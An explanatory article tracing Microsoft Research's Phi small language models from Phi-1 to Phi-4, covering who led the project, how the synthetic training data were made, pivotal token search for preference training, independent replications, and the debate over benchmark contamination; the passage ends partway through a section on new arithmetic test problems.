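# Microsoft Research's Phi small language models, from Phi-1 to Phi-4

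## The Phi models and the people who led them

Phi is a series of small language models that Microsoft Research began with Phi-1 in June 2023 and continued through Phi-4 in December 2024. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. The main Phi models were small for their time, with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters, while Google's PaLM, from 2022, had 540 billion. The researchers wanted to know whether better training data could make up for much of the difference in size.

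A few terms recur throughout. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, either a word or part of one. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Post-training is the training after pretraining that turns the model into an assistant. It usually starts with fine-tuning on example answers and often ends with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to train the model to favour the one marked better. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for scoring and comparing models.

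Before Phi, most progress had come from scale. Researchers had found "scaling laws", by which performance improves fairly predictably as models, datasets and computing power grow. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead varied the quality of the data in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, which introduced Phi-1. Three months later, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) asked in *Textbooks Are All You Need II* whether large scale is indispensable. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the project, explained the motive in Microsoft Research's *Panel Discussion* (2024). In his view, GPT-4 had shown that a very large network with a lot of data and computing power develops early signs of humanlike reasoning, but had not shown whether the size, the data or the computing power was necessary. He also claimed that "textbook-quality" data, meaning text that is clear, self-contained, instructive and balanced, cuts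 the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance a thousandfold. He conceded that the term was "a little bit fuzzy", which makes the thousandfold figure hard to check.

The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the plainest argument for why this might work. Scaling laws assume a fixed source of data, but that assumption fails when developers can use large models to filter web pages and write new text. Every Phi model relied on a much larger teacher model, so the experiments bear on whether the model people run can be small, but they don't show that anyone could do without large models.

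The figures below come from Microsoft's own reports (B is billion, T is trillion).

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | June 2023 | 1.3B | just over 50B | Short Python functions |
| Phi-1.5 | September 2023 | 1.3B | 150B | Common-sense reasoning |
| Phi-2 | December 2023 | 2.7B | 1.4T | General reasoning and language, for researchers |
| Phi-3-mini | April 2024 | 3.8B | 3.3T | An assistant that fits on a phone |
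| Phi-3-small | May 2024 | 7B | 4.8T | A stronger assistant with more multilingual data |
| Phi-3-medium | May 2024 | 14B | 4.8T | The Phi-3-mini data tried on a larger model |
| Phi-3.5-mini | August 2024 | 3.8B | – | More languages and longer documents |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | August 2024 | 42B, with 6.6B active | – | The same aims, with more capacity |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | August 2024 | 4.2B | 0.5T, on top of Phi-3.5-mini | Images as well as text |
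| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 14B | about 10T | Reasoning, above all in mathematics and science |

Phi-3.5-MoE is unusually large for a Phi model, with 42 billion parameters. It is a "mixture of experts" model, in which each expert layer has 16 separate networks and a router picks two of them for each token, so most of the parameters are unused for any given token.

The Phi models grew more than the founding question might suggest. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, and by that rule Phi-4 took about 2,000 times as much as Phi-1. The models used for comparison grew too. The Phi-1 team compared its model with StarCoder, which has 15.5 billion parameters, and the Phi-4 team compared its model with Llama models of 70 and 405 billion.

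### From bedtime stories to a phone

The idea goes back to a project with much smaller models. Ronen Eldan, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft, was reading bedtime stories to his daughter when he wondered how she had learned to connect the words. According to Microsoft's *Tiny but mighty*, that led him to ask how much a model could learn from only the words a four-year-old understands.

At the time, models with around 125 million parameters could rarely keep a text coherent beyond a few words. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) suggested that either English is too complex for a network that small, or ordinary training text is too broad, since a model that learns from Wikipedia has to absorb an immense number of facts along with the grammar. To test these explanations, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories in a small child's vocabulary, which kept grammar and simple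 reasoning but removed most of the breadth.

The hard part was getting varied stories, because a large model asked only for children's stories writes much the same one each time, even when its word choice is made more random. Eldan and Li therefore collected about 1,500 basic words and, for each story, drew a verb, a noun and an adjective at random for the model to work into the plot. They also drew random features, such as a dialogue or a bad ending. One prompt combined "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", and GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl who decorates her room in an ancient house until a storm brings the roof down.

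Models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to write several consistent paragraphs from these stories, in nearly perfect grammar, and training typically took less than a day on one graphics processor (GPU). In one example, Jane tastes Tom's soup and makes a face. A 28-million-parameter model continued the story sensibly, with Tom apologising for the bitter soup and finding her some bread and cheese. GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, had Tom scowl that "Your soup has to be fresh like your daughter". The comparison favoured the small model, because GPT2-XL had not been specialised for children's stories. The smallest models were also less coherent. Given a story in which a mother has just refused her daughter a dog, a 2.5-million-parameter model had the girl ask her mother for a dog. *TinyStories* is good evidence that a very small model can write fluently within a very narrow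 domain, but it left open whether the approach would work on a useful task.

Bubeck told Turing Post that work on Phi-1 began right after "Sparks of AGI", the 2023 paper in which he and colleagues examined GPT-4. They decided that to understand such models they had to build one, but they had no experience of training large models and only a couple of dozen GPUs. So they narrowed the scope to code. A large public dataset already existed, networks of about a billion parameters were known to handle the task, and OpenAI's HumanEval provided a simple test of 164 small problems in which the model writes a Python function from its description. Because they had so few GPUs, the team used less data and chose it carefully. They filtered existing code for educational value and had GPT-3.5 write textbooks and exercises, borrowing the random-prompt idea from *TinyStories*.

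According to Bubeck, the HumanEval score rose ten points a week, and after a month, at about 50%, the team called it a victory. Pretraining took under four days on eight GPUs and produced a model that solved 29% of the problems. Seven hours of fine-tuning on exercises then raised the score to 50.6%. Relying on a single test is risky because the score can be inflated if test problems leak into the training data, and Gunasekar and colleagues devoted a section of their paper to checking whether HumanEval problems had slipped into the exercises.

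Phi-1.5 kept Phi-1's architecture and widened the scope to include common sense. Li and colleagues estimated that it took about 1,500 GPU-hours to train, compared with more than 80,000 for Meta's Llama-7B. Phi-2 was twice the size and trained for 14 days on 96 GPUs, or about 32,000 GPU-hours. In the announcement post, *Phi-2*, the Microsoft Research team said it aimed to match much larger models, though its own would be "still far from the frontier models". Microsoft released both models for research as raw text predictors, without post-training.

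Phi-3-mini was a product, which Microsoft trained to be an assistant using fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO). It had the same block structure as Meta's Llama 2 so that existing software would work with it. Compressed to about 1.8 gigabytes, it ran offline on an iPhone 14 at more than 12 tokens a second. In Microsoft's own tests, it scored 69% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, against 71% for GPT-3.5. A derivative, Phi Silica, was meant to ship with Windows on the company's Copilot+ PCs.

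### Who led the work

Outside reports describe only Bubeck as the leader. He had been an assistant professor at Princeton before spending a decade at Microsoft. Bass (2024) wrote in *Microsoft artificial intelligence VP Bubeck to join OpenAI* that Bubeck had been overseeing the company's work on small language models. Srinivasaragavan (2024) wrote in *Microsoft VP of AI research leaves to join OpenAI* that he led the development of Phi.

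Bubeck's job changed as the models became commercially interesting. In December 2023, when he and Mojan Javaheripi wrote the Phi-2 announcement, TechRepublic gave his title as Partner Research Manager. By the panel of 30 January 2024, he was a vice president in Microsoft GenAI. This new team, led by Misha Bilenko, was to build smaller and cheaper conversational AI, and Microsoft had moved Bubeck and several other leading developers into it from research, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI is expensive and Microsoft needs to cut costs*. Bilenko first reported to Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. In March 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced that Bilenko and his team would report to Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder it had just hired to run Copilot.

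The other roles are less clear. Eldan and Yuanzhi Li supplied the starting point, and the Phi-1 paper explicitly credits them with it. Eldan and Bubeck also explained the project to Turing Post, where Eldan discussed at length the difficulty of making machine-written data varied, a problem he had encountered in *TinyStories*. Suriya Gunasekar is listed first on the Phi-1 paper and Li on the Phi-1.5 paper, but author order doesn't reliably show who directed what. Only five people appear on every author list from Phi-1 to Phi-4: Bubeck, Eldan, Gunasekar, Li and Yin Tat Lee.

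The lists also show how far the work spread. Phi-1 had 19 authors and Phi-1.5 had six, all at Microsoft Research. Phi-2 had 26 contributors, and the post credited Microsoft Research's Machine Learning Foundations team. The Phi-3 report, by Abdin, Jacobs and colleagues, has more than 100 authors, including Bilenko and people who worked on the safety training, and gives their affiliation only as "Microsoft". Phi-4 had 27 authors, and the affiliation was again Microsoft Research.

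### Departures and later models

On 14 October 2024 Microsoft said that Bubeck was leaving for OpenAI to work towards artificial general intelligence. Microsoft was both OpenAI's largest investor and its rival. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that most of his Phi co-authors were staying and planned to continue developing the models. Srinivasaragavan attributes the same point to Microsoft's statement, so it may have come from the company. Eldan later joined OpenAI too, according to a note that Turing Post added to its interview in 2025.

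Phi-4 appeared two months after the announcement. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) still lists Bubeck, Eldan and Li as authors, and Bubeck seems to have contributed substantially. The team tested the model on American school mathematics contests from November 2024 and had finished collecting its training data before the contests took place, so much of the work was probably done before he left.

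It is less clear who directed the project after him. Neither Bass nor Srinivasaragavan named a successor in October. The "Phi-4 Technical Report" thanks Ece Kamar, Doug Burger and Peter Lee of Microsoft Research for supporting the team, but it doesn't name a leader. Kamar ran AI Frontiers, a research group there, and at the January panel she had described Phi as the base layer on which her group's other projects could build.

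Microsoft expanded the fourth generation with Phi-4-multimodal, which handles speech, images and text together, and Phi-4-mini, a compact text model. It presents both on its page for the *Phi-4 Technical Report*. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* dates from April 2025. Microsoft still lists Phi-2 in its Azure catalogue, in an entry last updated in March 2026, and describes it as an open, unrestricted small model for safety research.

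## How the synthetic training data were made

Every Phi model learned from a mix of organic and synthetic data. Organic data is text that people wrote, such as web pages, books and code, while synthetic data is text written by another language model, called the teacher. The teacher also graded organic text so that the team could discard most of it, and its synthetic text taught what the remaining organic text covered badly. Between Phi-1 and Phi-4, the researchers kept changing the balance between the two kinds of data and put more and more work into checking and revising the teacher's output.

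### Phi-1: filtered code and machine-written textbooks

Gunasekar and colleagues began their work on Phi-1 with Python code from two public collections, The Stack and StackOverflow, which together held more than 35 million files and 35 billion tokens. They read random samples and found much of the code poorly suited to teaching programming. Many files depended on other files that the reader couldn't see, and others only defined constants or configured buttons. Interesting algorithms were often buried in long, badly documented functions.

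GPT-4 rated only about 100,000 samples for their educational value to a student learning basic coding. The team then trained a random forest classifier, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, to predict those ratings from a numerical summary of each file. They ran this classifier, which needs much less computing power than GPT-4, over the whole collection and kept about 6 billion tokens. In one published example, a few short functions that measure the distance between vectors received a high rating, while a text-editor plugin that mostly set variables to empty values received a low one.

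GPT-3.5 generated the other part, just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks and about 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. Repetition was a problem, as it had been with *TinyStories*. A language model tends to produce likely continuations, so a thousand requests for a chapter on Python tend to yield the same few concepts and examples, and a model trained on such text may memorise it. The researchers again varied the prompts to avoid this. They specified different topics and audiences for the textbooks, and for the exercises they mainly constrained the name of the function, since an unusual name needs an unusual problem.

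Fine-tuning on the small set of exercises raised Phi-1's HumanEval score from 29% to 50.6%, slightly above the 47% scored by GPT-3.5, which had written the exercises. Phi-1 also got better at things the exercises didn't cover, such as using external libraries. But the exercises and HumanEval share a format, so some of the gain probably came from practice with that format.

### Phi-1.5 to Phi-3: putting the web back

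For Phi-1.5, Li and colleagues chose 20,000 topics and generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text on science, daily activities and how other people think. They included samples of web text in the prompts for variety, but the only non-synthetic data in the training set was the 6 billion tokens of filtered code from Phi-1.

The researchers also trained two comparison models of the same size, one only on filtered web pages and code and the other on a mixture of all the data. The scores are percentages.

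| Test | Web only | Phi-1.5 (almost all synthetic) | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 60.4 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| HellaSwag (finishing everyday descriptions) | 47.8 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | under 3 | 40.2 | 44.6 |
| HumanEval (Python) | 17.2 | 34.1 | 41.4 |

Synthetic data made a large difference in mathematics but none on HellaSwag, which Li and colleagues thought relied more on memorised knowledge. The model trained on a mixture of synthetic data and web text did best on all four tests. It was also trained for twice as many tokens as Phi-1.5, so the web text may not explain all of the improvement.

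Starting with Phi-2, Microsoft Research routinely combined synthetic data with web pages it had filtered for educational value and quality. It also transferred knowledge from Phi-1.5 into the larger Phi-2, which sped up training and raised benchmark scores.

The team pretrained Phi-3 in two phases. The first used mostly web pages, to teach general knowledge and language. The second combined a more strictly filtered subset of those pages with synthetic text, to teach logical reasoning and specialised skills. The team now also filtered out some true and well-written text. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* gives the example of a Premier League football result, which might be worth learning for a very large model but takes up capacity that a small one could use for reasoning. Data chosen this way should suit some model sizes better than others, and there was some sign of that. On some benchmarks,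 going from 7 to 14 billion parameters helped much less than going from 3.8 to 7 billion, and the team suspected that the data weren't yet right for the larger model.

### Phi-4: seeds, rewriting and repetition

Abdin and colleagues argued that synthetic text has advantages even where organic text is plentiful. A person writing up a mathematics problem may work out the answer elsewhere and state it first, but a model can't usefully learn to predict an answer before the reasoning. A language model generates text in an order that another language model can follow. The team also rewrote facts from forum posts in an assistant's style, because a model trained on a fact only in forum posts would assign it a low probability in a conversation with an assistant.

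The researchers built about 50 broad types of synthetic dataset, each from its own set of "seeds". Many seeds were passages that had scored well for facts and reasoning, taken from web pages, books and code repositories. A model then rewrote each passage as an exercise, a discussion or step-by-step reasoning. The seeds had to be very clean, because a minor error in one could badly damage the text generated from it.

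The next step was self-revision, in which a model criticised its own draft and rewrote it. In one example, the seed was a scientific passage about stress and chemical changes to DNA. The first draft was a multiple-choice question, which the model criticised because a reader could answer it from the passage alone. The second draft brought in the hormone cortisol but was still judged too easy for advanced undergraduates, so the third added more biology and more tempting wrong answers.

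In instruction reversal, the team took existing code, had a model write the request that the code would satisfy, and put the request before the code in the training example. They then regenerated the code from the request and kept only the pairs in which the new version was close to the original.

The team also collected questions from websites and forums and had a model answer each one several times. It discarded questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or ambiguous if the answers were entirely inconsistent. For the remaining questions, it treated the most common answer as correct. This majority vote removes scattered mistakes, but it can't catch a mistake that the model makes most of the time. Abdin and colleagues found that questions written by people were "substantially more effective" than synthetic ones.

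The final pretraining mixture was as follows.

| Source | Share of training | Unique tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3T | 1.2 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290B | 5.2 |
| Other synthetic data | 40% | 290B | 13.8 |
| Code, both organic and synthetic | 20% | 820B | 2.4 |
| Academic papers, books and similar | 10% | 580B | 1.7 |

The synthetic row shows how the last column is calculated. Phi-4 trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and 40% of them, or 4 trillion, were synthetic. The team had only 290 billion unique tokens of this kind, so the model went through them about 13.8 times (4,000 ÷ 290). If the rewritten pages are also counted as synthetic, at least 55% of the text Phi-4 trained on was synthetic, but synthetic text made up less than a quarter of the unique non-code tokens.

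Abdin and colleagues tested whether repeating the synthetic data so many times was a problem by training pairs of models for the same length of time. In each pair, one model made 4 passes over the synthetic data and the other made 12, with fresh web text filling the rest of the training. The models with 12 passes scored higher on the MMLU exam.

That result led the team to test whether it could drop web text altogether, by training a 13-billion-parameter model without ordinary web text. The model beat Phi-3-medium on six of eight benchmarks, including HumanEval by 12.1 points and the MATH set of competition problems by 4.9, and tied on a seventh. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 14.8 points lower. When rewritten web pages made up half of the training text, that gap shrank to 7.7 points.

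The gains are hard to interpret, because the test model's synthetic data included new sources that Phi-3 had lacked. The loss is easier to explain, because textbooks can teach a method of solving equations through thousands of examples, but a model can learn an obscure fact only if the text contains it. Models trained only on synthetic data also made up more facts. The team therefore kept web pages in Phi-4's training data, even though a more heavily synthetic mixture had scored slightly better on average in short trials.

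### Pivotal token search

For Phi-4's post-training, Abdin and colleagues introduced a new way to make pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO). Ordinary DPO compares whole answers, so every token in the better answer gets some credit, including the bad ones. The researchers wanted to find the few tokens that determine whether a solution succeeds.

The example is an algebra problem. The equation x³ + 3x² + 4x − 11 = 0 has roots a, b and c, and x³ + rx² + sx + t = 0 has roots a + b, b + c and c + a. The task is to find t, which is the negative of the product of the second equation's roots. That product is −23, so t is 23, and anyone who forgets the minus sign gets −23.

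GPT-4o solved this problem in only 31% of attempts. In the solution the team analysed, its chance of finishing correctly was 0.42 after it wrote that t "corresponds to the", and rose to 0.93 when the next token was "negative". This was lucky, because GPT-4o gave "negative" a probability of only 0.31 at that point and "product" 0.66. Slightly later it began writing out the product with the token "(a", and the chance fell from 0.95 to 0.71, probably because the formula then appeared without its minus sign. Ordinary DPO would have rewarded that token too.

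The search finds such points as follows:

1. Choose a question with a checkable answer that the model gets right between 20% and 80% of the time, and generate a full solution.
2. Estimate the chance of success at any point by having the model finish the solution many times from there. Compare the results with the known answer or, for code, run tests.
3. Split the solution in two and measure how much the chance changes across each part. If it changes little, stop. If it changes a lot, split that part again, down to single tokens.
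4. Keep the single tokens that change the chance sharply, by at least 0.2 in the algebra example.
5. Build a DPO pair. The prompt is the question plus the solution up to that point, the preferred answer is one token that raises the chance, and the rejected answer is one token that lowers it.

In the algebra example, "negative" and "product" would make a natural pair. The method can miss a token if a rise and a fall in the chance of a correct answer cancel out within the same part of a solution. It also picks out choices that aren't mistakes. In another problem it ranked "cross-multiplying" above "multiplying both sides by", although both are valid, because the model was more likely to finish correctly after the first. So the training partly steers the model towards methods it already handles well.

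The first round of DPO, which used pivotal token search, raised the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 47.3 to 53.6, and the MATH score from 77.1 to 80.5. A second round, with GPT-4o judging whole answers, raised GPQA to 56.1 and left MATH at 80.4. The second round alone gave 52.4 on GPQA and 77.6 on MATH, which is more than half of the total GPQA gain but little of the MATH gain.

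### Did Phi-4 go beyond distillation?

Distillation means training a smaller model on a teacher model's outputs so that it acquires the teacher's abilities. Abdin and colleagues wrote that earlier Phi models "largely distill" their teacher, but that Phi-4 outscored its teacher, GPT-4o, on GPQA (56.1 to 50.6) and MATH (80.4 to 74.6). They took this as evidence that their methods "go beyond distillation", since a distilled model would not be expected to outperform its teacher.

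The claim that Phi-4's training went beyond distillation is fair if distillation means copying a teacher's answers. A majority vote over many answers can be more accurate than a single answer, and code tests and known solutions supply information that the teacher doesn't have. But GPT-4o was involved at nearly every step. For the second round of DPO, the team gathered about 850,000 pairs of answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4, and GPT-4o scored them for accuracy, style and detail. People had written the most useful questions. Phi-4 was also not the first Phi model to beat its teacher on a narrow test, since Phi-1 had done so on HumanEval.

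GPT-4o scored higher than Phi-4 on the other 11 of the 13 benchmarks in the team's main comparison. On PhiBench, a private test for which the team wrote original questions, GPT-4o scored 72.4 and Phi-4 scored 56.2. Phi-4 outperformed its teacher only on science questions and competition mathematics, the kind of problem its data and post-training had targeted.

Phi-4 scored 63.0 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, against 84.8 for GPT-4o and 78.7 for Qwen 2.5, a model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba. Phi-4 might not produce a strict table or a set bullet structure when a user asked for one. Abdin and colleagues called instruction following a real weakness of the model. They attributed it to synthetic data that concentrated on questions and reasoning, and expected targeted synthetic data to fix it.

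On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, Phi-4 scored 3.0, below the 7.6 of its predecessor, Phi-3-medium. This was partly because the team deliberately trained it to decline some questions. Without that training, Phi-4 would invent an answer to almost anything, including "Who is the 297th highest ranked tennis player?" The team ran it repeatedly on trivia questions to learn which ones it usually got wrong, then trained it to decline those. They also had GPT-4o write plausible but unanswerable questions, such as when a made-up person crossed the Atlantic, and trained Phi-4 to decline those too.

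SimpleQA's scoring penalises a model for declining to guess. Its F1 score combines the share of all questions that the model gets right with the share of its attempted answers that are right. If a model answers everything and gets 6% right, both shares are 6%, and so is F1. Suppose that after training it gets 3% right and 3% wrong and declines the other 94%. Half of its attempted answers are now right, but F1 is 2 × 0.03 × 0.5 ÷ 0.53, or slightly under 6%. The score falls because the model has given up some lucky guesses, even though it has also stopped giving wrong answers to 91% of the questions.

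Most users would prefer the second model, but the change in behaviour accounts for only a few points, and GPT-4o scored 39.4. Phi-4 had learned far fewer obscure facts, and it still sometimes produced a made-up biography for a plausible-sounding name.

### Independent tests

Microsoft didn't release the Phi training data, so other researchers have tested the general approach with their own datasets. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to write textbook chapters from keywords and to rewrite existing web pages. Models trained only on the textbooks were notably worse at predicting new text than models trained on unfiltered web pages. Models trained on a mixture with one-third textbooks overtook the web-page models after about 20 billion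 tokens, but those trained on a mixture with two-thirds never did. The advantage of the one-third mixture seemed to fade as models grew. Rewritten pages worked much better. When they made up one-third of the mixture, models with large training budgets reached the same prediction accuracy 5 to 10 times faster.

This counts against training only on textbook-style data, but it doesn't refute the Phi papers, because Kang and colleagues measured how well models predicted ordinary English and left out mathematics and code, where synthetic data had helped Phi-1.5 most.

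In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) instead used 12 benchmarks, including school mathematics. Models trained on Cosmopedia, an open collection of synthetic textbooks and blog posts, averaged 10.3, compared with 13.8 for those trained on a good filtered web collection. Models averaged 14.3 to 15.3 when half their training data was ordinary web text and the other half was web pages that a language model had rewritten as tutorials, question lists, tables or mathematics problems. Without the ordinary web text, scores fell for all four formats, though only slightly for the mathematics problems.

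The two studies disagree about the best proportion of synthetic text. Kang and colleagues found that the best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%, while Niklaus and colleagues got their best results with 60% to 80% synthetic text. The difference between predicting text and answering benchmark questions may explain some of the disagreement. Both results seem to support Phi-4's combination of synthetic text, rewritten pages and ordinary web pages more than Phi-1.5's nearly all-synthetic recipe.

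Niklaus and colleagues also encountered the Phi-1 team's problem with repetition. One generator, a Qwen 3 model, followed the required format perfectly in a sample of 1,000 outputs, but 7,619 of 10,000 outputs in a larger sample opened identically. Another generator, SmolLM2, was less reliable, often leaving solutions incomplete, but its more varied text produced better models. For most kinds of rewriting, increasing the generator's size beyond about 1 billion parameters brought little benefit. Rewriting may therefore not require a teacher as large as GPT-4, but it remains unclear whether a small model could write Phi-4's harder reasoning exercises.

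The most favourable evidence comes from *Beyond Rephrasing* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the Chinese company Tencent. The researchers replaced the ordinary books, which made up 8% of the mixture in a later stage of training, with synthetic textbooks based on retrieved documents. The average score on 28 benchmarks rose by 1.09 points. Science and mathematics gained the most (1.86 points) and knowledge the least (0.43), much the same pattern as in Phi. Almost all of the gain disappeared when the researchers split the same textbooks into separate sections, which suggests that models learn more from a coherent book than from the same passages presented separately. Each version was trained only once, so a difference this small may be partly due to chance.

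Some observers think the Phi approach has spread to OpenAI, which Bubeck joined in 2024. In August 2025, Goedecke argued in *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5* that the company's downloadable gpt-oss models resemble Phi, with strong benchmark results but weak general knowledge, including on SimpleQA. He suspected that OpenAI had used heavily filtered or synthetic data, partly because such data make a model safer to release. This is an inference, since Goedecke works at GitHub, which Microsoft owns, but said he had no inside knowledge. He also wrongly described the Phi models as trained exclusively on synthetic data. The official model card, OpenAI's *gpt oss*, lists trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, which is consistent with a Phi-style dataset but also with many other kinds.

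## Whether the benchmark scores were contaminated

The case for the Phi models rests largely on benchmark scores, which mean less if the training data included test questions, a problem called contamination. The data may contain a question word for word or a version with different names, numbers or phrasing. A reworded version can still reveal the answer and is much harder to find.

A developer can also train a model for a particular test without using any of its questions, for example by training it on hundreds of thousands of generated short Python exercises when the test asks for short Python functions. This isn't cheating, and it helps anyone who wants a model to write such functions. But it makes comparisons misleading, because a rival model trained without such exercises may look less capable than it is.

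The usual check for copied questions looks for n-gram overlap, or sequences of n words that appear in both the training and test texts. This requires the training data, which Microsoft hasn't released. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) describes other approaches. Researchers can write new questions, keep a test private, or add "canary strings", unique markers that make a leaked test file easy to recognise. They can also probe the finished model, for instance by giving it a benchmark's name and the start of a question and checking whether it produces the rest.

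Searching for matching words can miss reworded test questions. LMSYS (2023), a research group that evaluates language models, proposed a two-step search. A program first finds the training texts closest in meaning to each test question by comparing embeddings, numerical summaries of text. A strong model such as GPT-4 then checks whether any of those texts rewords the question. LMSYS reported that this removed rephrased questions significantly better than existing methods.

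### Phi-1's own checks

Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's exercises had sharply raised Phi-1's HumanEval score, so Gunasekar and colleagues focused their contamination checks on those exercises. They first searched for 13-word sequences that appeared in both an exercise description and a HumanEval question. Four questions had a match, and the team judged all four to be false positives. In one case, both texts define an integer's frequency in the same words, but the HumanEval task is to find the largest integer that occurs at least as often as its own value, while the exercise is to compute a sum of squared frequencies.

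This is decent evidence against copying, but it can't rule out rewording. Gunasekar and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-3.5 might tend to write functions close to those in HumanEval. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) later supported this concern when they found HumanEval contamination in synthetic data from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also found that 8% to 18% of HumanEval overlapped with pretraining collections such as StarCoder-Data, so contamination may also have raised the score of StarCoder, the main rival in the Phi-1 paper.

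For a second check, colleagues who had seen neither the exercises nor the final model wrote 50 new problems in HumanEval's format. They tried to make the problems unlike anything in real code or coding exercises. One problem was to write a function that sorts and joins two lists, squares the entries at even positions, drops small values and removes duplicates. GPT-4 graded the solutions and gave credit for partly correct logic.

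On the 50 new problems, Phi-1 scored 0.52 and StarCoder 0.51. That difference is negligible, though Gunasekar and colleagues called Phi-1's score "significantly higher." Phi-1-small, a version with 350 million parameters, scored below StarCoder on the new problems (0.45 to 0.51) but above it on HumanEval (45% to 33.6%), which contradicts their statement that both tests ranked the models in the same order. Partial credit may have narrowed the differences between models, so Phi-1's smaller lead on the new problems doesn't prove contamination.

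Comparing Phi-1 before and after training on the exercises is more reassuring. Its score on new problems rose from 0.37 to 0.52. Memorised HumanEval answers can't explain that improvement, although practice with the format could.

In the third and most informative check, the team removed exercises that resembled HumanEval problems and fine-tuned the model again on the rest. They measured resemblance using embeddings and syntax trees, which represent a program's structure without its comments or variable names. Requiring a 95% match between trees removed 42,500 of the 879,500 exercises. Lowering the threshold to 80% raised the number removed to 354,000.

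The table converts the published percentages into numbers of problems solved. A "matched" problem had at least one similar exercise in the original data. StarCoder was tested with a prompt that improved its score.

| Threshold | Model | Matched problems solved | Unmatched problems solved | Total of 164 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Phi-1 | 58 of 71 | 25 of 93 | 83 |
| 95% | Phi-1, retrained | 53 of 71 | 30 of 93 | 83 |
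| 95% | StarCoder | 41 of 71 | 27 of 93 | 68 |
| 80% | Phi-1 | 69 of 116 | 14 of 48 | 83 |
| 80% | Phi-1, retrained | 61 of 116 | 13 of 48 | 74 |
| 80% | StarCoder | 53 of 116 | 15 of 48 | 68 |

At the 95% threshold, the original Phi-1 solved 17 more of the matched problems, those that resembled its exercises, than StarCoder did, and two fewer of the unmatched ones. Its whole lead therefore came from the matched problems. These were also easier in general, since StarCoder solved 58% of them and 29% of the others.

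Removing the exercises that most closely matched benchmark problems and retraining didn't lower Phi-1's total score. The retrained model solved five fewer matched problems and five more unmatched ones, so near-copies among the exercises don't explain the score.

The heaviest pruning cut the lead over StarCoder from 15 problems to six, and the retrained model trailed slightly on the unmatched problems. Gunasekar and colleagues still described Phi-1 as ahead "by a large margin", but chance could plausibly produce a lead of six problems out of 164. Some of the drop may also have come from training on 40% fewer exercises. Retraining after removing the same number at random would have helped separate this effect from that of contamination.

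The team pruned only the exercises, so problems similar to those in HumanEval could have remained in the textbooks or the filtered code. The team had also used HumanEval to guide the project from week to week, according to Bubeck. During fine-tuning, they saved the model every 1,000 steps and kept the best of the six versions. If they chose it by its HumanEval score, that would have inflated the result a little even with clean data.

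### The dispute over Phi-1.5

The argument became public in September 2023, after the release of Phi-1.5. Li and colleagues had presented school mathematics as one of the model's strengths. Susan Zhang, an AI researcher, posted examples in which the model solved problems perfectly in the benchmark's format but made mistakes when the format changed slightly. She argued that this suggested memorisation, and called on Microsoft to release the training data so that others could check.

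Her examples are suggestive, but memorisation isn't the only explanation. Gunasekar and colleagues had already reported that Phi-1 performed substantially worse when a prompt contained grammatical mistakes, which they attributed to too little variety of language and style in the training data. A model trained on very uniform text may fail when the format changes even if it has never seen the question.

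Pratyush Maini noted in a blog post on the model that the Phi researchers had responded to Zhang, but he chose not to take sides on whether test questions had leaked. Rylan Schaeffer wrote a parody paper based on the suspicion, *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need*, about a tiny model that achieves perfect scores by training only on benchmarks.

Maini was more concerned about the choice of topics. Li and colleagues said they had selected their 20,000 topics through "intricate iterations" but did not disclose how. Maini pointed out that someone who knows what a benchmark covers can ask a teacher model for text on just those subjects, and might do so without intending to game the test.

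Maini also questioned the claim that Phi-1.5 had learned to follow instructions without instruction fine-tuning. The model card recommended question-and-answer prompts, so he inferred that the pretraining data probably contained a lot of text in that format. OPT-1.3B, a Meta model of the same size in the comparison, had not been trained that way. Maini thought OPT might do better than Phi-1.5 if it were.

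Two small experiments supported Maini's view that Phi-1.5 was narrow. Phi-1.5's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was on average 2.1 times that of OPT-1.3B on the Pile, a broad collection of texts. Maini then had GPT-4 write 120 questions about internet slang, such as what "GTG" means (got to go). Falcon-RW-1B, another model of about the same size, scored 0.228 for similarity to the expected answers, against 0.158 for Phi-1.5.

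Neither result shows that test questions leaked. A model trained almost entirely on synthetic textbooks should be worse at predicting ordinary text, and 120 slang terms are a very small test. But both results do suggest that Phi-1.5's strengths depended heavily on the subjects and formats Microsoft's researchers had chosen.

### New arithmetic problems

A better test of leakage is to write new questions that closely resemble the old ones. Hugh Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, the benchmark of school math word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. The company spent about $180,000 paying people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

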